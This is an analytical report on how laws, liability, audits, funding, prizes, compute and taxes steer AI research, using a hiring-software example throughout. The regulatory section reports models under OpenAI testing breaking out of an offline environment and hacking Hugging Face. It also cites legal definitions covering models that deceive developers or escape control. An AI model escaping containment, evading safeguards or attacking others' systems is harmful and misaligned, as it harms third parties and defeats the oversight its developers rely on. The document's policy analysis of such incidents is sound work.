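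The university group can therefore train version A, compare it with version B and publish a paper without having any duties under the Act. The Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, so once the software company sells the model to employers, the company will have to manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, although these duties do not yet apply. The group would lose its exemption if it tried the model on real applicants, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

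A rule about products can still influence research. A company that will have to document its training data has a reason to choose better data at the start, and it can pass the requirement on to a university partner in a contract. But the rule has this influence only if the developer plans to sell, so it doesn't affect a group that only wants to publish or a company that currently plans to keep its model for its own use.

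The boundary between research and product is less clear for the largest models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the duty to notify can arise during training. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

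### State laws in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says one is unlikely in the near term and that the laws of California, New York and Illinois effectively set a national compliance standard. The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

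Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Wrongly rejecting applicants, as the screening model does, falls outside this definition regardless of how many people are affected.

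The state laws apply earlier in development than the EU exemptions might suggest. Under the RAISE Act, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a frontier model. Large developers must describe how they manage risks from using a model inside the company, and send the state a summary of their assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule. They may not develop a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, though the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. SB 53 also requires confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

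These provisions let a developer train any model it likes, as long as it files the required documents and follows its own framework. The duty to report accidents also has gaps. Under the RAISE Act, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident would count only on other grounds, for instance if the model had deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

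New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The difference has little practical effect for now, because hardly any university could pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It would start to matter if computing became much cheaper or a state lowered that threshold.

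The table gives the position in late 2026. It includes two newer Californian laws on auditors and China's ethics-review measures.

| Law | Status | Reach before release | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Limited: exempts development before release, but some notices fall due during training | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
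| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Risk from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Development and internal use, with a university exemption | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Development and internal use | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026, state has until January 2028 to set up the scheme | None required | None for developers |
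| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026, registration compulsory from January 2029 | None directly, since it regulates auditors | Removal from the register |
| China's science ethics measures | In force since December 2023 | Review before a project starts | Depends on other laws and rules |

The American part of this table could change quickly. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The New York law changed before it took effect. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026.

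### Old laws and unreleased models

General laws can apply to research that the new AI laws don't cover. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an offline environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service".

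Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His office calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint's main allegation is that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its models.

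In this case, California is trying to attach legal consequences to how a company does research. If California wins, other developers will have a reason to spend more on secure testing even where no AI law requires it. If it loses, the gap in the newer laws will look more serious. Either way, such a broad duty is hard to follow, because a laboratory may not learn what counts as adequate isolation until a court decides.

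Florida has asked for a more drastic remedy. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, applied for a temporary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. The company could not pay to continue, as it could with a fine, so a gain of €90 million or €700 million makes much less difference.

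### Who checks the developer's own account

When a developer alone writes, applies and reports on its framework, outsiders have little chance of finding a breach. Illinois has therefore passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

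Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

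An annual audit raises p in the deterrence condition. An auditor with the developer's files should fairly easily find a missing risk assessment that an understaffed state office would probably never discover. But she checks whether the developer met its documentation duties and followed its framework, so a developer could pass with a framework that requires very little.

California regulates AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly leaves developers free to ignore these organisations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

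AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls that a developer needs to comply with Californian law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids them to audit their own work or to assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must also list whatever they could not examine. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

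### Review before the project begins in China

China intervenes earlier. In 2023, its Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, which require institutions that do ethically sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee. Researchers whose work uses people's personal data, or may endanger health, public order or the environment, need the committee's approval before they start. The screening project would need approval because it uses old job applications. A committee could ask why the group wanted to predict recruiters' past decisions while the target was still easy to change.

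Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks, and systems that merge people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour or emotion. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released separate draft AI ethics rules for comment. Under the draft, committees would examine matters such as the selection of training data, the fairness of a model's design and whether people could keep control of the model.

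The Chinese rules cover which problems researchers choose to study, which European and American laws hardly regulate. Their effects depend heavily on who decides what counts as a benefit. A review of algorithms that influence public opinion could prevent mass manipulation, but it could equally stop research that embarrasses the government. A similar approval requirement in the United States could also run into constitutional limits. In China, committees inside the institutions that want the research to go ahead do most of the checking, so the breadth of the rules is a poor guide to how strict they are in practice.

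### Liability and insurance

Liability means that whoever causes harm has to compensate the victims. A developer that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to avoid them, so the legislature does not need to know which safety test works best. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, relied partly on this idea when he opposed a coordinated slowdown in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that developers carry enormous liabilities if their models do damage.

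The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of €10 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs €200 billion. The expected damage is

0.001 × €200 billion = €200 million.

The developer can lose only what it owns, however, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × €10 billion = €10 million.

A precaution that costs €50 million and removes the risk would be well worth the money for society but not for the company. Economists call a defendant that can't pay for all the damage it causes "judgment-proof". The company can pay for damage below €10 billion, so liability can work quite well for ordinary accidents at rich companies. It works worst for extreme accidents and for small developers, who have little to lose.

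Insurance can narrow this gap. An insurer that has to cover the losses will want to inspect the developer's precautions and can charge less for safer designs. In the example, €30 billion of cover would raise the money at stake to €40 billion and the expected loss to €40 million. If the premium accurately reflected that loss, the developer would have a stronger incentive to buy the €50 million precaution, but doing so would save it money only if the cover were larger still.

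Developers have little reason to buy this much insurance voluntarily, since most of it protects other people, so a legislature would have to make it compulsory. Insurers would also struggle to set the price, because they have no record of AI catastrophes and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. If they charged every developer the same premium, insurance would make matters worse, because a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common pool, but the law also caps what they owe.

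Small harms pose the opposite difficulty. A wrongly rejected job applicant rarely knows that the model was at fault, and her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. But it covers only injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would not help the applicant. The New York law and the Illinois text also create no private right to sue over breaches.

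Legislators also have to decide whether good conduct should protect a developer from claims. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given certified developers a full defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. Later drafts would have had courts presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This is probably the best version, because it rewards a developer for a sound audit without letting a lenient auditor block the victim's claim. But it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit than the earlier drafts did.

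By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have freed developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers that had been negligent but not reckless could therefore have avoided paying damages for such harms by publishing these two documents.

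### The case for early duties, and its critics

The main argument for legal duties that apply during research is that liability works poorly for extreme damage. Baum's point about penalties after a catastrophe supports the same conclusion. Early duties also make sense for less dangerous systems such as the screening model, because their makers settle the main design choices long before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered it.

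Critics reply that regulators don't know enough to intervene so early. Nobody can say with confidence which experimental methods will turn out to be dangerous, and the people who know most usually work for the developers. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, is based on the size of a training run because size is easy to measure, but a more efficient method could produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

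The state laws deal with this by making developers explain their own methods and by helping officials learn. New York's new office will receive incident reports and may add reporting requirements. From 2028 it must also send the governor and legislature an annual report, including any changes to the law it recommends. California's agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a reasonable way to begin under uncertainty, but when the developer writes the standard, the state gives up much of its power to demand a safer design than the developer had in mind. The objection therefore counts strongly against detailed technical rules and much less against duties to test, record and report.

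A second worry is that companies will treat the rules as box-ticking, producing the required documents and building the same system as before. The state laws even give developers a reason to promise less. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, vague commitments are safer than precise ones, and the most conscientious developer could face the greatest legal risk.

Audits partly answer this objection, since an auditor can discover that a described test never took place, but they do not make a weak test stronger. Minimum content requirements would help more, such as a rule that every framework must name the result at which the developer will stop training. The current laws require developers to describe their thresholds but let them choose the level. No one knows yet whether even good audits change research, because the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than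 a year away. A useful early check would be to compare the tests that developers ran before and after the laws took effect, and to count the models they altered or delayed as a result.

Finally, strict rules may drive research abroad, but this is less likely when a rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they are based. The EU Act covers foreign providers that place their models on the European market, and New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, even in part. A laboratory that moved from New York to Texas would still be covered by New York's law unless it also gave up its customers in New York.

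There was also no sign of companies leaving California in the first year of SB 53. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total. But these figures cannot predict how companies would react to a strict law, because half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million gives a laboratory little reason to move.

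The market-access argument is also weaker for research that never leads to a sale. Rules on products still bind a developer who moves abroad but sells in the country, but they don't cover work that stays in the laboratory. Rules on laboratories do cover that work, but only until the laboratory moves abroad. Countries that want to bind early research therefore need matching rules elsewhere more than countries that regulate only products.

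## Grants, prizes, computing access and taxes

Funders can support research that product laws miss, including work at its earliest stage, work abroad and work that will never lead to a sale. However, funders see only what applicants promise to do, and have to guess what those applicants would have done without the money.

### What a grant can change

If a foundation offers €500,000 per project for research on fairer hiring software, groups that already study discrimination are the easiest to attract. The money lets them hire another student or run a larger test, so more of this work gets done, but nobody changes direction. A group that builds ordinary screening models might apply too, but it would have to learn new methods and drop other plans. The foundation could also pay for doctoral places. New students have no earlier research to give up, but they need years of training and a supervisor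 who knows the subject.

Some applicants will change only the description of their work. The university group from the screening example could retitle its project "fair recruitment" and build version A as planned. Requiring the group to pass an ethics review might catch this, but only if the reviewers looked at the design.

Suppose the foundation funds ten projects for €5 million in total. Five would have found other money, three are old projects under new titles, and two groups build something different because of the grant. The foundation has paid

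€5 million / 2 = €2.5 million

for each research change, five times the price of a grant. This may be too harsh on the foundation, since the five groups that would have found other money can now use that money for something else. If they spend it on more fairness research, the foundation deserves some of the credit. If they spend it on a better version A, the foundation has indirectly helped to pay for that.

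The number of funded projects is therefore weak evidence that grants redirected research. A better test is to compare the winners with applicants of similar quality who narrowly missed a grant. The comparison should cover what both groups built, because a count of papers with "safety" or "fairness" in the title would include the three renamed projects.

### How far scientists will move

The most direct estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2–3 million each for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours.

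Myers wanted to know how much money would make up for having to change topic. He scored how similar each scientist's publications were to each call, using software that compares the words of two documents and gives more weight to rare terms. Two texts about the same unusual virus, for example, count as closer than two texts that both mention "cells". He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. There were about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million possible pairings, and about 5 in 10,000 pairings led to an application.

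If scientists apply more often when a call is close to their past work, and also when it offers more money, comparing the two effects shows how much extra money it would take to get them to move further from that work. But a larger sum also attracts more rivals, which lowers everybody's chance of winning and makes money look less attractive than it is. Myers corrected for this by estimating how many competitors each scientist would expect. In one version of the corrected model, a one-standard-deviation change in the call's similarity to a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation change in money.

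A targeted call mainly attracts people who were almost working on the topic already. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

Myers's main estimate is that scientists would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project that is one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Expected funding is

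E = p × A,

where p is the chance of winning and A is the size of the award. The average first-year award in his data was $399,237, including overheads. If the chance of winning stays the same, the award for the less familiar project must be

4 × $399,237 = $1,596,948,

or about $1.2 million more in the first year. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives a similar figure of an extra $1 million a year.

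A funder could also improve the odds of winning. Suppose scientists normally have a 20% chance of winning $400,000, so E is $80,000. The funder can raise E to the required $320,000 by offering a 40% chance of $800,000 or an 80% chance of the original $400,000. If scientists already win more than a quarter of the time, better odds alone cannot quadruple E, so the funder also has to offer larger awards.

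One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. In Myers's illustration, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her closest option is a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV is one standard deviation further away, though most outsiders would consider it much the same work. Moving from building recruitment software to studying its effects on applicants could well be a bigger change.

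The estimate probably overstates how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics may be ones that scientists find dull or risky. Some of the extra money would then compensate scientists for working on an unattractive topic rather than for the effort of switching. A call on a fashionable AI topic might need to offer much less.

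### Does the change last?

Getting scientists to apply is only the first step, since they could win the money and carry on as before. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, describes a test of whether they do, based on how the NIH awards grants. Panels organised by scientific field score the proposals, but institutes organised largely by disease fund them, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of funding if one institute has more to spend that year.

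Myers used these differences to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant. Winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. This is good evidence that targeted grants redirect some research temporarily, but a funder who wants a permanent new field would have to keep paying or offer much larger sums. Myers estimated before publication that scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in their work, which is more than any common type of NIH grant provides.

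He measures research direction from the words in the papers. That works fairly well in medicine, where a scientist who writes about brain tumours has usually studied them. It would work less well in AI, where "safety" can refer to anything from a filter for rude language to a proof that a system stays within limits. For an AI version of the study, somebody would need to inspect the methods, data and released models.

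Targeted calls can still be worthwhile even when it is expensive to get scientists to change topics. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He suggests that funders might pay directly for the change of topic. He knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory switch its focus, although a year of retraining might cost less than persuading an unprepared group to bid for a large project.

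Researchers who do switch take a professional risk. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study that found a "pivot penalty": the further researchers move from their previous work, the worse their papers do. The penalty also applied to scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. It affected younger and older researchers alike, so a lack of reputation in the new field is an unlikely explanation. The study attributed the penalty to the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar discipline.

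AI researchers may find it easier to change research topics than biologists. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an AI group can use the same computers to train a screening model or look for its faults. But AI researchers give up more by switching if companies would pay them well for their existing skills. The NIH figures are therefore a reason to expect substantial switching costs in AI, but a poor basis for setting grant sizes.

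### What happened when the US restricted stem-cell funding

Funders can also steer research by withholding money. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, but only for cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private, state or local money to create and study new lines. The policy gave this work its first clear access to federal money, but on narrower terms than many scientists had hoped.

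Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 core papers on these cells, published between 1998 and 2000. For comparison, they also counted papers citing 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that emerged at the same time and was unaffected by the policy. They then compared citing papers from the United States with those from elsewhere.

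A made-up example shows why they needed the second field. Both fields begin with 100 papers a year in the United States and 100 abroad. A few years later, RNA interference research has grown to 200 papers in each place, while stem-cell research has grown to 120 in the United States and 200 abroad. American stem-cell research has increased, but it is 40% below the 200 papers one would expect from the other field. This kind of comparison is called difference-in-differences.

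The real shortfall was 35–40% over the whole period. It was largest at the start, in 2002 and 2003, when American output was about 59% below the expected level. It averaged 29% in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

Much of the recovery took place at rich universities. After 2003, output at the 25 leading American universities returned almost to the expected level, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept the work physically separate from its federally funded laboratories, as the policy required. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001. State programmes came too late to explain the start of the rebound, since their first research project grants were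 not available until December 2005.

Furman and his co-authors cannot fully separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the uncertainty that preceded it. American output was already about half the expected level in 2001, even though many of that year's papers must have been under way before the August announcement. Their method also misses any research that did not build on the 16 core papers. Still, the timing and the contrast with RNA interference make it hard to attribute the whole decline to chance or a general weakening of American science.

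The restrictions therefore delayed the research and shifted it towards institutions with other sources of money. Something similar would probably happen if public funders refused to support a disputed kind of AI. Large companies have their own research budgets, and leading universities could turn to them or to donors. Departments without either source of funding would have to stop. Much the same research might still be done, but public funders would have less influence over the people doing it.

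### Money for AI safety

Most current programmes pay for work the funder wants. The table lists four public and philanthropic examples. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder of ambitious research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large American funder.

| Programme | Money | What researchers must offer |
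|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and true to their intended purpose |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Work towards mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a given setting |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million | A project in one of 21 listed research areas |
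| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy | Basic research on making systems that learn from data demonstrably safe |

The programmes differ in how narrowly they define the research. Open Philanthropy named areas and let applicants propose the projects, so a researcher could often choose one close to her past work. That makes the programme easier to fill but less likely to change what researchers work on. ARIA started from a particular theory of how to make AI safe. It can move researchers further from their past work if they join, but whether the public money is well spent depends more heavily on that theory being right.

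The Alignment Project combines grants with computing time from Amazon and money from several other partners, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, which is enough for a useful evaluation, and the institute could compare them with the applicants it rejected. No published study seems to make this comparison for any of the four programmes, so the sums and the number of projects measure effort, not how many groups changed what they built.

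Philanthropists pay much of the cost. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the arrival of transformative AI. That is more than the two British programmes combined. Transformer also reports that American federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. Their priorities can also change with the government.

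Some of the philanthropic money goes to newcomers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. This suggests that a shortage of interested young people is no longer the main obstacle. The rise in applications is weaker evidence that money created the interest, because AI became far more prominent over the same years. An extra training place may achieve little if the graduate cannot find a supervisor or a job afterwards.

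Students and funders can influence established academics. Transformer gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal numbers produce its answers. Demand for advisers led some university researchers who study language software to take it up. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, drily explained why in 2024: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Other researchers in their field complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods, so some of the apparent growth in mechanistic interpretability may be older research under a new name.

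A small group of funders can also send many researchers in the same wrong direction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it partly to grantmakers' views. Google DeepMind has since reduced some of its own interpretability work. This doesn't prove Hendrycks right, because a company may drop a project for many reasons, but it is a good argument for having several funders with different theories. Transformer has an interest in this, since Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

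This money goes into a field that was small. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research in that period. The figure is several years old, depends on what counts as safety, and leaves out work that companies don't publish. If researchers have since begun to describe ordinary reliability tests as safety work, a new count could show a higher share without any change in the research.

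### Paying only for results

Unlike a grant, a prize is paid only after the researcher has done the work and succeeded. The funder doesn't need to know in advance who is likely to solve the problem, but must describe success precisely enough to judge the entries.

Consider a prize of $100,000 for a test that reveals hidden discrimination in hiring software. A researcher who thinks she has a 5% chance of winning values it at

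0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000.

A researcher with a nearly finished test will probably enter it for a prize, but she won't spend six months on a new one unless she also expects a good publication. A prize can therefore draw attention to a problem and bring existing work to light quite cheaply, but it rarely pays for a long change of direction. It also favours people who can afford to work without pay and win nothing.

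The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 shows how well a precise criterion can work. Its organisers offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models performed worse than smaller ones, since such tasks might reveal faults that would grow as the technology advanced. They received 99 entries and paid only for the 11 that won prizes, whereas a grant programme would have paid for the disappointing projects too. All 11 prizes were at the lowest level, because no entry met the organisers' standard for the higher ones.

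The prize also shows how quickly a criterion can become outdated. Google researchers soon tested a still larger model on the 11 winning tasks and found that, on most of them, performance no longer got steadily worse as models grew. The tasks were still useful for research, but a funder that had treated them as permanent warning signs would have been misled.

### Computing time as a grant

Some researchers want to study beneficial designs but lack the computers to do it. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A university researcher with a €500,000 grant cannot afford that. She can study small models, accept a company's terms for access to a large one, or take a job at the company.

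Public computing schemes are meant to widen this choice. The National Science Foundation and other American agencies began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on public and company machines, and some also get access to data and commercial models. The first call for applications gave priority to research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An official task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, far more than the pilot received.

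California's plan is at an earlier stage. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, creates a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. The group must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but it can't begin work until the legislature funds it. The law alone does not allow researchers to apply for access to CalCompute.

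Computing time on a particular machine is harder to divert to other purposes than a general grant, which a professor can use to free other money for an unrelated project. The operator can also record how many hours a project used and stop it if it breaks the conditions. But the operator cannot easily tell from the hours alone whether the group trained version A or version B, so someone still has to examine the work.

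Cheap computing also lowers the cost of all kinds of AI research. If a public cluster accepts all good proposals, it may produce more fairness research and more careless recruitment models at the same time. The cluster could still be worthwhile, because academics who don't depend on companies are freer to criticise those companies' products. But it would steer research only if it reserved time for particular problems or attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something less useful.

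Even a reserved cluster limits what researchers can build. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI cost about £225 million and has 5,448 chips, around 5% of the number that Transformer gives for a leading model. That is plenty for testing models and training modest ones, but not enough to develop a safer alternative at the scale of the largest companies, which can also buy new chips sooner than most governments can approve a budget.

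### Taxing and subsidising the direction of innovation

Grants and public computing resources are small compared with private investment in AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have therefore argued that governments should use taxes and subsidies to influence which technologies companies develop. Companies look for the design with the highest after-tax profit, and a tax that reflects harm to others can change which design that is.

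Suppose the software company in the screening example expects a yearly profit of €5 million from version A and €4.4 million from version B. The government introduces a yearly tax of t euros for each percentage point of the gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women. The company's profit is then

π − t × g,

where π is profit before the tax and g is the gap. Version A has a gap of 20 points and version B a gap of 5, so version B becomes more profitable when

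15t > €600,000,

or when the tax exceeds €40,000 a point. A subsidy of more than €600,000 for version B would have the same effect on this choice, but the taxpayer would bear the cost. Unlike a fixed limit of 10 points, the tax also gives the company a reason to look for a version C with an even smaller gap.

Acemoglu, like Korinek and Stiglitz, is concerned mainly with work and wages. He and two colleagues estimated that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25%, and equipment and software at only about 5%. If a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110, taxes at those rates raise the costs to $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine. The firm then buys the machine, although it uses more resources. Taxes can therefore steer research unintentionally, by giving developers a reason to design AI that replaces workers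 even where a tool that helped them would be more productive.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that it may be better to encourage technologies that raise the demand for poorer workers, even if they reduce total output somewhat, because in practice taxes discourage some useful activity and many people who lose from a new technology never receive compensation. If a government could compensate them at no cost, it could let companies maximise output and share the gains afterwards.

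Steering may also take less time than it seems. New inventions build on old ones, so a leading technology attracts more research and extends its lead. Acemoglu and his co-authors showed in a model of clean and dirty energy that temporary taxes and research subsidies can be enough if the clean technology is a good substitute, because companies continue developing it without support once it has caught up. In the NIH results, however, scientists drifted back towards their earlier subjects after a targeted grant. A temporary subsidy for beneficial AI is likely to have a lasting effect only if it leaves behind something that people want to keep using, such as a good dataset, a profitable product or a group of trained specialists.

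### Can a government know which design is better?

Critics object that officials cannot tell in advance which designs will be beneficial. A tool that helps radiologists today may replace them in five years, and a method invented to make chatbots polite may also make them more persuasive. Companies with good lobbyists would present whatever they were already building as the beneficial option. These critics think governments should fund basic science, punish proven harm and leave the direction of research to people who know more about it.

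Supporters can reply that governments already steer research by buying military systems, choosing topics for grants and taxing labour and software at different rates. Declining to choose a direction leaves these influences in place. Governments have also pushed private research in a useful direction before. For instance, public support for solar power helped lower its cost enough for it to compete with coal in many places.

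A rough estimate is sometimes enough. Society is better off with version B if each point of the gap does more than €40,000 of harm a year. An official who is confident that the figure lies between €60,000 and €200,000 doesn't need a more exact one, because version B is better throughout that range. If the figure could be anywhere between €10,000 and €200,000, a tax may do damage. If the tax were €50,000 per point and the true harm were €10,000, the company would switch to version B and society would lose €450,000 a year.

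The case for using grants and taxes to steer AI research is strongest where people agree on the harm and can measure it. Solar power met both conditions fairly well, since nearly everyone who accepted climate science wanted lower emissions, and a power station's emissions are easy to estimate. Hiring software is a harder case because an official must first choose between rival definitions of fairness. A tax on the risk of losing control over a future system would be harder still, because nobody has a reliable way to measure that risk.

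A government that doubts its own judgement can tax the harms it can measure and let companies find the design. It can use grants and prizes for problems that nobody can measure yet, and spread them over several competing approaches so that it does not spend the whole budget on one mistaken theory. Of these instruments, only grants would directly reach the university group. The group earns no taxable profit from version A, so a tax would affect its choice only if the software company asked for a different model.

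## Ethics review before money is released

A funder can also attach conditions to a grant, such as requiring researchers to explain, before they receive the money, how their work might harm society and what they will do about it. Universities already review the ethics of research, but in the United States they look mainly at harm to study participants.

### What review boards leave out

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that approve research on people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, trace these boards to the Belmont Report of 1979. The report was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Federal regulations, the Common Rule, made the report's principles requirements. A board checks, for example, that participants have consented and that the risks to them are reasonable.

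Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes this passage as the reason for its own scheme. Most AI projects never reach a board, because boards such as Stanford's don't regard studying an algorithm as research on people. If the screening group needed approval to use old job applications, the board could ask how the group would store them, but not how the finished model would treat next year's applicants.

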